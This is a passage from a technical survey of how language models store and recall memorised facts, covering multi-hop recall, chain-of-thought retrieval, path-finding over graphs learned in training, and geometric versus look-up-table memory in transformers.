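| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Accuracy fell with each added step, as expected if the model was retrieving the facts in turn. A model that had memorised the answer to the short question would still need the extra steps to recognise the city. Subramani wrote many of the questions himself, so they were probably not in the training data, but the test was small and informal.

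Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block without writing it down (Fortune, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). Subramani suspects that this gives the model several chances to retrieve a fact. That would fit Kohli and colleagues' small-scale results, but Astra also differs from Sol in other ways, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general ability.

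We know less about how ordinary models make the hops than the small experiments suggest. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether large models retrieve the facts in layer order, and describes cases where they seem to recall the later fact directly.

### Written steps as an aid to recall

Whether a model recalls a fact can depend on the steps it writes before answering, even when the question asks for a single fact. Gekhman and colleagues found that a chain of thought let models recall facts they could otherwise almost never produce, and ran several controls to find out why.

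Repeating "Let me think." had improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, but perhaps only because the model works better in the mode its developers had trained it to use for reasoning. To test this, the researchers compared the long repetition with a single "Let me think." in the same mode. The long version did better, so the extra computation itself must have helped. On one set of questions, however, accuracy improved up to about 2,000 tokens of this filler and then declined, and filler never matched a real chain of thought.

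To test the effect of content, they extracted the facts that the model had written in its chain of thought, leaving out any statement that answered the question. They then switched the chain of thought off and put these facts in the prompt. The model did considerably better with the facts than with a control prompt containing meaningless text of about the same length.

One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. Without a chain of thought, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. With one, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. It also answered Birendra when given only the facts about the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when given meaningless text instead. Besides bringing up the right topic, the written facts let the model apply a simple procedure to stored material, finding its place in a memorised sequence and continuing from there.

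The control may overstate the effect in other cases. The researchers removed statements that linked the answer to the question, but not every mention of the answer. A list of facts could still contain the right name in another context, and the model might have picked it out.

False facts in a model's chain of thought can lead it to a wrong answer. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple factual questions, final answers were correct 71.1% of the time when every fact in the chain of thought was right and 32.2% when at least one was wrong. Much of this gap could arise because models get both the facts and the final answer wrong more often on obscure topics. But attempts with a false fact were also correct less often than attempts at the same question without one. Written reasoning can therefore improve recall, but it depends on the accuracy of the facts the model has already recalled.

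### Stored facts that models fail to recall

If writing steps helps a model find what it has stored, it must store some facts that it can't readily recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a study by Google Research and the Technion, measured this gap for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply the missing piece when given the passage leading up to it. It counted the fact as known only if the model could also usually answer four questions about it, two in the original direction and two in reverse.

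GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without a chain of thought, and 11–12% with one. The Gemma 3 models, which are smaller, had stored fewer facts. The version with 1 billion weights had failed to store 85% of them, and the version with 27 billion had failed to store 23%.

The gap between storing a fact and recalling it is wider for rare facts than for popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages in the sample and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. A chain of thought added 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. It also reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

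Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A model had to succeed at only one of two tasks to count as having stored a fact, but had to answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing it. The passage before a missing fact, typically about 100 words long, also gives a model much more context than a short question does, and may sometimes let it infer the answer. The differences between popular and rare facts are harder to explain this way, because the same definitions apply to both.

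The researchers also checked whether a chain of thought helps only by making answers more varied, so that more of them are right by luck. Models trained to reason became more consistent, giving the correct answer in a larger share of attempts at the same question. Since the questions concern single facts, the researchers think the chain of thought mostly helps models find the answer rather than derive it. This supports a weak form of the reverse account. Recall of hard-to-reach facts can depend on the same written process that models use for reasoning, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could recall most of their stored facts without it.

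## Finding paths in a graph from memorised edges

Finding a path through a graph can require a model to combine many more memorised facts than a two-hop question does, and to pick out the ones that lead towards the goal. Path-finding is therefore a harder test of the foundation account.

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them. In a directed graph, each edge leads only one way. A path is a series of nodes, each with an edge to the next, and one node can reach another if a path leads from the first to the second. If an airline flies from Oslo to Paris and from Paris to Lima, Oslo can reach Lima even without a direct flight.

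Researchers use path-finding as a simple model of planning. Each node stands for a situation and each edge for an action, so a plan is a path from the present situation to the goal. In Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle that Kambhampati's group used, the nodes are arrangements of blocks and the edges are legal moves. With three blocks, the graph has 13 nodes. A mathematical proof can also be treated as a path from axioms to a theorem, although many steps need several earlier results at once, which an ordinary graph cannot represent.

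A model can get a graph's edges from the prompt or from its weights. If the prompt lists the edges, the model can look them up there, and memorised edges are of no use when every question has a new graph. If the prompt names only the start and the target, the model must recall the edges from its weights.

### A rule for choosing the next node

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied graphs stored in a model's weights. They trained small transformers on paths through a single directed graph. Each training example gave a start node, a target node and a valid path between them. In the test, the model received a new pair of start and target nodes and had to write a valid path.

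A simple rule solves the task. At each step, the path extends from the current node to any adjacent node (one that the current node has an edge to) that can reach the target, until it arrives there. The rule needs only two tables, one listing each node's adjacent nodes and the other listing the nodes it can reach.

Take a graph with five nodes and four edges: A→B, A→E, B→C and C→D. To get from A to D:

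1. A has edges to B and E. B can reach D but E is a dead end, so move to B.
2. B has an edge only to C, which can reach D, so move to C.
3. C has an edge to D, which is the target.

The path is A, B, C, D. If the tables are correct, the rule always finds a path when there is one, though not always the shortest.

Wang, Shen and colleagues proved two theorems about this rule. The first is that, for any graph, a one-layer transformer can follow the rule and give valid paths with probability as close to 1 as desired. Their proof sets the weights by hand, storing the adjacency table in the feed-forward part and the reachability table in the attention part. The embeddings must grow in proportion to the number of nodes. The proof shows that such a network can exist, but not that training would produce one.

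The second theorem describes what training does to a simplified transformer that always attends to the target. Its score for a possible next node k is a sum of two numbers:

score of k = M(current node, k) + V(target, k)

The higher the score, the more likely the model is to choose k. The theorem shows that training keeps lowering M only for steps that never occur in the data, so M comes to resemble a table of the edges in the training paths. V likewise comes to resemble a table of the nodes that appeared on training paths to each target. The first node of a path doesn't count, because the model learns only from the nodes it has to choose.

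The researchers checked this on a ten-node graph with three training sets. The first contained only single edges, the second also included some longer paths, and the third contained every possible path. M matched the graph's edges in all three cases, while V matched only the reachability present in each training set.

They also trained ordinary transformers, with up to six layers, on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. In the one-layer models they examined, attention went almost entirely to the target for the smaller graphs, as the theory assumes. Extra layers and attention heads hardly improved accuracy, but accuracy dropped as the graphs became too large for the embedding size. Both results make sense if the models mainly store tables.

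This fits the foundation account, because the model finds paths for new pairs by combining two sets of memorised facts. But the model also looks up whether a node can reach the target, rather than working it out.

### Two known segments that the model cannot join

The weakness appears when no training path shows that a useful node leads to the target. Suppose the training data for the five-node graph contains each edge on its own and the path B→C→D, but no path from A to D. A person could join A→B to B→C→D. In the training paths that end at D, C and D appear after the start, but B appears only as the starting point.

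The table shows how the model would score each possible move from A towards D if every entry in its tables were 0 or 1.

| Next node | Adjacent to A | Can reach D | Seen reaching D in training | Score with true reachability | Score with observed reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B scores highest with the true table, but all four nodes tie with the observed one, so the model might move to the dead end or to a node that has no edge from A.

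The trained networks had the same gap. When one node could reach another but no training path had shown it, the average weight for the pair was almost the same as for nodes that could not reach each other.

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on accuracy in graphs with 100 nodes. They grouped the test questions by how far the start was from a node that had appeared on a training path to the target. The table also includes a model they trained to predict two nodes ahead.

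| Distance from the start to a node seen reaching the target | Predicting one node | Predicting two nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the start itself) | 92.6% | 94.6% |
| 1 edge | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| 2 edges | 63.8% | 72.6% |
| 3 or more | 30.8% | 43.8% |

The standard model's overall accuracy was 89% because few test questions belonged to the last two groups. An average score can hide the failure almost completely. Even the 63.8% does not necessarily mean that the model joined segments, since a node often has several edges that lead to the target and the model could pick one by luck.

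The failure resembles the one on two-hop questions, although writing out the steps usually helped there. Here the model already writes its path one node at a time, but that doesn't help with the first step, because it has to choose between B and E before writing anything about what lies beyond them.

Wang, Shen and colleagues blame the training objective. The model predicts the training paths best when its probabilities match how often each node follows each combination of current node and target. In the example, raising B's score whenever the target is D would also make the model slightly more likely to choose B when it is already at B, where the training path continues to C. Learning the true connection would therefore make the model worse at predicting its training data.

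### Whether other training removes the limit

If the objective causes the failure, a different objective might fix it, and Zhong and colleagues' method partly does. Suppose the training data also contains the path F→G→C→D. At F, the model must predict both G and C, the node two steps ahead. Training then gives credit to every node that the model has learned to connect to C. That includes B, so the model starts to treat B as leading to D, although no training path shows this.

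The same update also makes the model slightly more likely to step from F to B, which is not an edge. The benefit was larger than the harm in most tests. In Blocksworld, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.7% with the largest training set. But the model still failed on more than half the questions in the hardest group, so it learned only some of the missing connections.

Reinforcement learning gives the model another way to discover paths. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), from the same group as *ALPINE*, compared it with further training on the same fixed set of paths. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for each valid path, raised accuracy on new pairs of nodes, while further training steadily lowered it.

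The researchers proved that, with the simplest form of reward, each round of reinforcement learning is equivalent to training on the correct paths the model has just produced. On this analysis, reinforcement learning's advantage comes from exploration, which adds paths missing from the original data. The model may therefore be memorising more connections rather than learning to deduce them. Its paths also became less varied, until it produced only one for each pair. Accuracy on new pairs then began to fall.

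Another method, Q-learning, comes closer to joining segments. It sets the value of a step partly by the value of the best step that could follow, so credit for reaching the target passes back along the edges. The researchers rewarded the model for arriving and penalised it for using edges that did not exist. They proved that its scores would then approach:

score of k = adjacent (1 or 0) + can reach the target (1 or 0) − 1

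In the five-node example, B would score 1 and the other three nodes 0. Unlike the tables in *ALPINE*, this formula contains the true reachability. But the proof assumes the model keeps trying every combination of target, current node and next node, which gives it far more experience than a fixed set of paths would.

The shape of the graph also matters. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that transformers can learn to infer connections in grid graphs, where nodes are points on a regular grid and every edge between neighbours runs in a fixed direction. Performance stayed consistent as the grids grew. This is probably because a model can work out whether one node can reach another by comparing their positions. If all edges run east or north, a node can reach exactly those nodes that are neither further west nor further south. An irregular graph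 has no such shortcut. *ALPINE* also assumes that the weights hold something like tables, whereas *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes a form of storage that may encode more than separate edges.

A model can also use memorised edges to check a path. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) examines models that have to stop if their last step was invalid. The paper describes how a transformer checks the step by selecting the row of stored edges for the previous node and reading the entry for the current one, which is again a general procedure applied to memorised facts. Giving each node a score and adding the two scores would not be enough. In the five-node graph, A→B and C→D are edges but A→D and C→B are not. The two real edges use the same four scores as the two false ones, so the two pairs have equal totals, and no threshold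 can accept both real edges and reject both false ones.

### When the prompt contains part of a memorised graph

The same rule can work without memorised edges. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer that takes the edges from its input. One attention head finds the current node's neighbours, another finds the nodes that can reach the goal within a certain number of steps, and a third counts visits to each node. The network computes reachability from the input edges, so it doesn't need to store which nodes lead where.

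A trained model may do some of both. Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, trained five-layer transformers on small graphs cut from a larger background graph. Each prompt listed the edges of one small graph, then a start node and an end node, and the model had to give the shortest path between them using those edges. Because all the prompts came from the same background graph, the model could also memorise edges across examples.

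The researchers traced which internal components contributed to each answer, using the method Anthropic used to study addition in Claude. They identified two mechanisms. One is token merging, in which the model combines the representations of nodes that belong together. For example, to find the path from node 4 to node 7, one model merged the edges 4→5 and 5→7, and so chose 5 as the next node. In denser graphs, more of this merging happened in later layers.

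The other mechanism, structural memorisation, is recall of the background graph. When the researchers gave a trained model a single node and no list of edges, it predicted mostly true neighbours of that node. In a model with larger embeddings, the embedding layer alone was enough to recover all of a node's neighbours. In a smaller one, the information was spread more evenly over the layers.

To see how the two develop, the researchers used a background graph of only ten nodes and removed 40% or 60% of its edges for each prompt. They gave the model two tests during training. In the first, it received only a start and an end node, and any valid path through the background graph counted as correct. In the second, it had to use only the edges in the prompt. Accuracy on the first test reached 100% early in training, while accuracy on the second rose more slowly. The model had learned the whole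 background graph before it learned to use only the edges in the prompt.

With 50 nodes, the model took longer to learn the background graph and less time to learn to use the prompt. It still sometimes gave paths whose edges existed in the background graph but not in the prompt. The prompts in this experiment included every edge between the chosen nodes, so these paths must have passed through nodes that were not in the prompt.

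These results are evidence that path-finding models memorise edges and that memorised edges influence their answers, but weaker evidence that the models need those edges to reason. In the ten-node graph, memorisation came first, but, as with grokking, the order alone does not show that reasoning depends on memorisation. The graph also has at most 90 pairs of different start and end nodes, so a model could reach 100% on the first test by storing one path for each pair. When the prompt leaves out some edges, remembering them hinders the model. The invalid paths in the 50-node experiment look more like recall overriding the prompt, as the substitution account would predict, than recall supporting reasoning.

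Dai, Lo and colleagues did not remove the model's recall of neighbours to see whether path-finding suffered, which would test the causal claim directly. Another test would be to train a model on unrelated graphs, so that it has no background graph to memorise, and check whether token merging still develops. In their short workshop paper, they acknowledge that small networks trained from scratch differ from real language models.

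### Tracing larger language models

Dai, Long and colleagues (2025), in *GraphGhost*, extended the tracing to pretrained models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, including Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.1 8B. They began with another five-layer transformer, which found 98% of paths correctly and again merged neighbouring nodes in its middle layers. They then gave the larger models questions about mathematics, logic and science, and traced each token of an answer back to the earlier tokens that contributed to it. The graph in this part of the study is the resulting map of the model's own activity.

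They then ranked the points on this map by importance and set the activity to zero at one point at a time. The table gives the average share of answers that changed, as judged by another language model.

| Points switched off one at a time | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten most important | 58% | 46% | 28% |
| The next ten | 38% | 34% | 25% |

This is the kind of causal evidence that the study of background graphs lacks, but it concerns a different question. The most influential points usually belonged to spaces, full stops and words such as "the", which occur in almost any text. Switching off the activity for spaces in the last layer of Qwen3-0.6B changed 97% of its answers, perhaps only because the model could no longer write properly.

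Some of the changes did affect reasoning. In one problem, a drawer held 7 crayons and a desk held 6. Sam then put 4 more crayons and 8 pairs of scissors on the desk. Qwen3-0.6B wrongly added 7, 4 and 8 to get 19 crayons, but reached the correct total of 17 after the researchers switched off its activity for full stops in layer 25. On another question, the model began to answer in Chinese when they switched off its activity for "the" in layer 20. These cases show that changing particular points in the network can alter a chain of reasoning, but not that those points store memorised facts or edges. The experiments did not test whether removing such facts would make the models reason worse.

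### Whether training on graphs teaches a general skill

Large language models can also fail to find paths when the prompt contains every edge. Dai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 whether two nodes were connected and, if so, by which path. On the hardest undirected graphs, with a list of each node's neighbours in the prompt, it recognised 98% of connections that were five edges long but gave a valid path for only 76%. When the two nodes were not connected, it said so only 30% of the time. GPT-4 seems to have been biased towards saying that nodes were connected, so the 98% figure overstates how often it found a path.

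Fine-tuning on graph problems can raise such scores, but the improvement may depend on patterns in the training examples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?* (2024), using NLGift, a set of 37,000 problems. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on one kind of problem and tested them on another. Most of the problems involved deciding whether two nodes were connected, finding the shortest path, ordering the nodes so that every edge points forward, or calculating how much could flow through a network.

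The researchers used two standards. A model met the basic one if fine-tuning made it significantly better at the new kind of problem, and the strong one if it achieved at least 80% of the gain it would have got from training on that kind directly. For example, GPT-3.5 found 32.6% of shortest paths in large graphs without fine-tuning, 49.2% after training on small graphs and 65.0% after training on large ones. Training on small graphs therefore gave it (49.2 − 32.6) / (65.0 − 32.6), or about 51%, of the gain from training on large ones. It met the basic standard but not the strong one.

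When only the wording, the numbers or the structure of the graphs changed, the models met the basic standard in 75% of tests and the strong one in 35%. When the task changed, for instance from finding shortest paths to ordering nodes, they met the basic standard in 33% of tests and never met the strong one. The last tests used real-world questions with a graph-like structure, such as putting the steps of an everyday activity in order. After fine-tuning on artificial graphs, the models met the basic standard in only 6% of these cases and got worse in 69%.

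The clearest sign of a memorised pattern comes from changing the wording of the problems. Fine-tuning Llama to judge connections from sentences such as "node 1 is connected to node 3" raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 67.2%. When the same kind of problem described friendships between people, its accuracy was 51.8%, almost the same as without fine-tuning. A model that had learned to follow edges should have kept some of the gain. GPT-3.5 kept some, rising from 73.6% to 82.6% on the friendship version. Across all the wording tests, GPT-3.5 met the basic standard in 21 of 24 cases and Llama in 12.

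Failure to transfer between tasks is weaker evidence for the substitution account. Finding a path and calculating the flow through a network require different methods, so a model could have learned one properly and still fail at the other. Each model also trained on only 500 examples, or 1,000 for the real-world tests, and may have learned a rigid way of answering that worked poorly on other questions.

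The training method again seems to matter. *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment*, a 2026 paper, describes models that learned from rewards or from comparisons between better and worse answers, instead of copying fixed solutions. They showed statistically significant improvements on artificial graphs and real-world tasks. This fits the finding that small transformers generalised better when they explored paths for themselves. However, according to *Generalization in Graph Reasoning*, attaching a specialised network for reading graphs to a language model consistently led to poor results on unfamiliar problems.

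Zhang and colleagues tested only two models, both from 2023, so their figures are weak evidence of what current models can do. In *Are LLMs Truly Graph-Savvy?*, which covers later models, four reasoning models (o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) solved more than twice as many problems as general-purpose models, whatever their size. However, the problems involved constructing graphs that obeyed given rules rather than finding paths, and none of the four is a current model.

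## How memorised edges can encode whole paths: the path-star experiment

In the *ALPINE* experiments, transformers memorised the edges of a graph but often failed to join them into paths that were absent from the training examples. In a later paper, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained models to memorise graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. These models, however, could pick the right first step towards a destination 6 to 10 hops away, even when the full path had not appeared in training.

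The paper, which dates from 2025 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that the models did not store the edges as a plain list. In a summary for general readers, Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare what the models formed to an atlas. A model that has learned only which countries border each other gives every country a location, and can then determine that a route leads from one country to a distant one. If this is right, a model completes much of the task of finding a path when it memorises the edges.

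### A graph with one hard choice

A path-star graph has a central node from which several arms of equal length run outwards without meeting. Suppose the centre is S and there are two arms, A–B–C and P–Q–R. The model receives the end of one arm, called a leaf, and has to write the path from the centre to that leaf. For the leaf C, the answer is S, A, B, C.

Only A is hard to choose. Once the path has reached A, it can only continue to B and then C. At S, however, the model must choose between A and P, and the edges S–A and S–P don't show which arm ends in C. The simplest method is to trace the path back from the leaf C to B and then A, and then write it in the opposite order. The model has to finish tracing back before it writes A.

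Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the task in 2024 so that models trained to predict the next token would fail. In their version, each prompt lists the edges of a new, randomly labelled graph in random order, then names the centre and the leaf. Noroozizadeh and colleagues repeated this test on graphs with 2, 10 and 20 arms, and the models did no better than picking an arm at random.

The models fail because, during training, they predict each node with the correct earlier nodes in view. To predict B after A, a model only has to find the edge that leads on from A, and it soon learns to do this. Predicting the later nodes then no longer trains it to work back from the leaf. It has to learn to choose A from its attempts at that step alone, and a partly correct method does not improve its predictions there. A model that works back from C only as far as B still has to guess between A and P.

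A transformer can solve the task if it is trained differently. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes transformers that reason backwards from the end of the path after being trained to predict two nodes ahead. Writing the path from the leaf to the centre is also easy because there are no junctions in that direction, as *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out. The models that failed on forward paths wrote reversed ones perfectly.

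### Success with memorised edges

Noroozizadeh and colleagues replaced the new graph in each prompt with one large graph that the model had to store in its weights. In some training examples, the model had to name a node adjacent to a given one, and these examples covered every edge in both directions. In others, it had to produce the whole path from the centre to a given leaf, but these covered only 75% of the arms. The researchers tested the model on the remaining arms, whose edges it had seen only one at a time.

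The models were 12-layer transformers trained from scratch. On unseen paths, their accuracy reached 100% in the best cases and was well above chance in the others. In a graph with 10,000 arms, a random guess at the first node would be right 0.01% of the time. Mamba, a network that does not use attention, had similar success.

The researchers then trained the model only on the edges and on the first node of each path, leaving out the later nodes. Its accuracy on the first node of unseen paths still reached 100%, so it could learn to predict that node without training on the rest of the path. In the full task, the models also learned the nodes of a path in no particular order. If they were learning to work back from the leaf, one would expect them to learn the nodes nearest to it first.

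This success is surprising if the model stores edges separately. It would have to look up one edge after another, up to ten times, in a single forward pass, and training would reward only the final result. Even with two options at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 combinations, and only one would improve the model's answers. The experiment also lacks features that made earlier tasks easier. All paths in a graph have the same length, so the model cannot start with short ones, and the arms do not overlap, so it cannot reuse part of a training path. Earlier successes at reasoning without written steps involved graphs of about 200 nodes or only two hops. But the idea that such searches are hard to learn is based on intuition and results from other tasks, and the paper does not prove it for this one.

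The models failed to find forward paths in the large graphs when their training examples showed edges in only one direction, either outwards or inwards. The researchers connect this failure with the reversal curse. Adding a few blank tokens after the leaf, which gave the model more computation before it answered, made it learn faster.

The path-star graph also requires only one real decision. In a harder version, every node along the way had two branches. Accuracy was still above chance, but much lower when the model was tested on whole branches for which it had seen no training paths. *Geometric Memory Reproduction* (Poveda, 2026) attempted a partial replication on tiny graphs, with mixed results.

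### A look-up table or a map

The usual view is that a model stores facts in an associative memory, which works like a look-up table. After node u, the score of a possible next node v is:

score = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

Φ(u) is the embedding of node u, and W is a grid of weights. The embeddings are arbitrary labels, nearly at right angles to one another, so comparing two of them reveals nothing about the graph. All the information about the graph is in W, where each edge adds an entry that raises the score of one pair of nodes. Pairs without an edge score about 0.

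Noroozizadeh and colleagues propose that the models form a geometric memory instead. In its simplest form, there is no table:

score = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

This is the dot product, which multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds the results. It is large when the embeddings point in similar directions. The embeddings now have to store the information about the graph, and nodes several hops apart can have a high score even if they never appeared together in training.

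Suppose a graph has a red arm with nodes R1 to R11 and a blue arm with nodes B1 to B11, numbered from the centre outwards. The prompt gives the leaf R11, and the model must choose between R1 and B1. In a look-up table, R11 has an edge only to R10, so R1 and B1 both score 0. To find the answer, the model has to follow the edges from R11 back to R1, which takes ten look-ups.

Now suppose each embedding has two numbers, with red nodes near (1, 0) and blue nodes near (0, 1). Let R11 be (1, 0), R1 be (0.8, 0.2), B11 be (0, 1) and B1 be (0.2, 0.8). The score of R1 after R11 is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the score of B1 after R11 is 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.2. The table gives the scores for both leaves.

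| Leaf in the prompt | R1, look-up table | B1, look-up table | R1, map | B1, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R11 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B11 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With the map, the model only has to compare the leaf with the nodes next to the centre and pick the best match. The comparison would be no harder if the arms had 100 nodes each. A graph with 10,000 arms needs more than two dimensions, but not 10,000, because a few hundred dimensions have room for very many directions that are nearly at right angles.

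The trained models had embeddings of this kind. The researchers compared each leaf's embedding with that of the first node on every arm, and found that leaves were closest to the first node on their own arm. This held for both transformers and Mamba on the large path-star graphs.

To test whether the models needed such embeddings, the researchers froze a transformer's embeddings at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the network. This model had not learned the path-star task after 50,000 passes through the training data, whereas ordinary models began to improve within a couple of thousand. This is the most direct evidence that the layout matters. However, freezing may also make the edges harder to memorise, and the researchers describe the result as preliminary. A sharper test would be to give one arm's leaf the embedding of another arm's leaf and see whether the model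 then chose the other arm.

### Explanations that fail

A model could fit its training data by storing the edges either way. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several plausible reasons why it would form a map and rejected them all.

When the researchers trained models on single edges alone, leaves still ended up closer to the first node on their own arm, so path examples were not necessary for this useful arrangement. The researchers then fine-tuned an edge-trained transformer to name the first node of some paths, and it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths. That accuracy usually collapsed with further training, so the result shows that the edges had produced a useful layout, but not that the model could use it reliably.

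Lack of room for a look-up table does not explain the maps either. By an earlier theoretical result, a network whose embeddings have about 400 numbers can store roughly 400², or 160,000, associations. A graph with 50,000 edges needs only 100,000, even when each edge is stored in both directions. The researchers also trained networks on tiny graphs, such as a ring of 15 nodes and a 4 × 4 grid. The networks memorised all the edges even with frozen embeddings, so a table was possible, but they formed maps when the embeddings were trainable.

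A map is also no easier to learn than a look-up table. In the tiny graphs, a wide network with frozen embeddings formed a look-up table within two training steps, while a map took 100 to 200. The comparison is inexact because the table formed at a learning rate too high for the map. Still, the table forming sooner than the map resembles grokking, in which a network memorises its training data before it generalises.

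The last candidate explanation is that a map takes less space than a table. Wang, Yue and colleagues explained grokking on two-hop questions this way, but a map saves no space in a path-star graph. By the paper's rough formulas, a table for 10,000 arms of length 10 needs about 17 bits per node (log₂ 10,000 + log₂ 10), while a map needs about 44 (log₂ 10,000 × log₂ 10). Measured by the size of the weights, the two are about equal.

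These experiments show that none of the four pressures is necessary for a map to form, but some still have an effect. When the embeddings started with large random values and the learning rate was low, a network stored the ring of 15 nodes as a pure look-up table. Raising the learning rate or penalising large weights produced a map instead. The researchers accept that a subtler kind of simplicity, which they did not measure, might favour the map.

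### How averaging can produce a map

Part of the answer may be spectral bias, the tendency of training to keep the broad patterns in a graph and lose the fine ones.

Suppose each node in a ring of 12 has a number. In a broad pattern, the numbers rise smoothly to 1 on one side of the ring and fall to −1 on the other. In a jagged pattern, they alternate between 1 and −1. If every number moves halfway towards the average of its two neighbours, the jagged pattern disappears at once, because every 1 has two neighbours at −1 and moves to 0, and every −1 likewise moves to 0. The broad pattern keeps about 93% of its height after one round and half after ten.

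Such patterns are called eigenvectors of the graph. The broad ones describe its overall shape. On a ring, two broad patterns, one a quarter-turn ahead of the other, give each node two coordinates that place it on a circle. In a path-star graph, the broad patterns separate the arms.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a very simple network, similar to the Node2Vec method, that consists only of embeddings and compares them directly. According to their equations, early training does roughly what the example describes, moving each node's embedding towards the average of its neighbours' embeddings. The jagged patterns fade, and the updates become almost zero while the broad patterns remain. Each embedding had 100 numbers, far more than the tiny graphs needed, but the network arranged the ring in only two dimensions. Training on single edges can therefore produce information about the whole graph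 even when the embeddings have more dimensions than they need.

This does not explain why a transformer prefers a map to a table, and the cause is still unclear. The simple network has no separate grid of weights, so it cannot form an ordinary look-up table, and the two kinds of storage never compete. Transformers formed less tidy maps than this network, and the researchers suspect that transformers mix the two kinds of storage. The mathematical argument is also informal and incomplete.

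### Why the *ALPINE* models could not join paths

The *ALPINE* models failed on much smaller graphs. Their two tables, one for edges and one for observed reachability, are associative memories because they store each pair of nodes separately.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that the *ALPINE* models failed because they trained only on paths, while their own models also memorised edges as separate pairs. The *ALPINE* data did include single-edge paths, so seeing the edges cannot by itself explain the difference. But those examples also named a start and a target. In the path-star data, one node directly predicted its neighbour, which may do more to pull the two nodes' embeddings together.

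The direction of the edges may matter more. The edges in *ALPINE* ran one way, and the path-star models also failed on large graphs when they were trained on edges in only one direction.

The model also needs different information for each type of graph. In a path-star graph, it only has to know which arm a leaf belongs to, and closeness is enough for that. In the *ALPINE* graphs, it has to know whether one node can reach another along one-way edges. A dot product is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself distinguish a node that leads to D from one that D leads to. A dead end such as E, which has an edge from A, may also lie close to nodes on the right path.

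Training the *ALPINE* models on separate edges in both directions would show whether the training data or the shape of the graph is responsible. Until someone does this, the two results are compatible. Memorised edges can support path-finding, depending on how the model learned them and what the task requires.

### Graphs that models memorise without a map

Transformers seem to memorise some graphs without forming a map of them. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained small transformers on graphs of 60 nodes until the models had memorised at least 99.9% of them. They then used a rank correlation to measure whether nodes further apart in the graph also had embeddings further apart. A value of 1 would mean that the two orders matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. Some models learned single steps and others learned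 from random walks of eight nodes.

| Graph | Trained on single steps | Trained on walks |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Ring | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Random graph, three edges per node | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Ring with extra neighbours and some random shortcuts | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that a map forms only when the graph and the task make the nodes different enough from one another. In a chain, each node has exactly one successor, which the model can predict from an arbitrary label.

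The result for the ring is less informative than it looks. Its edges ran one way, so a node's immediate predecessor counted as 59 steps ahead of it, and even embeddings arranged in a perfect circle would score badly. However, the embeddings of neighbouring nodes were hardly closer together than those of other nodes, so the models do seem to have stored the ring without a map. When the researchers repeated the experiment with edges in both directions, the chain and the ring still had much weaker layouts than the graph with shortcuts.

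This conflicts with the maps that Noroozizadeh and colleagues found for a ring of 15 nodes. However, the networks differed in size and training, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues had also produced a look-up table for a ring by changing the starting values and the learning rate. Reddy and colleagues did not test a path-star graph, as their star had only single nodes around a centre, with no arms to tell apart. Their results therefore do not undermine the path-star experiment, but they show that perfect memorisation does not guarantee a useful map.

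### From graphs to facts

Ordinary facts involve many relations, such as a person's birthplace, employer and spouse. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to such facts. They used 4,096 invented subjects with up to 16 relations each and random answers. A one-layer transformer memorised all 16 relations with embeddings of 128 numbers, but needed at least 512 when the embeddings were frozen.

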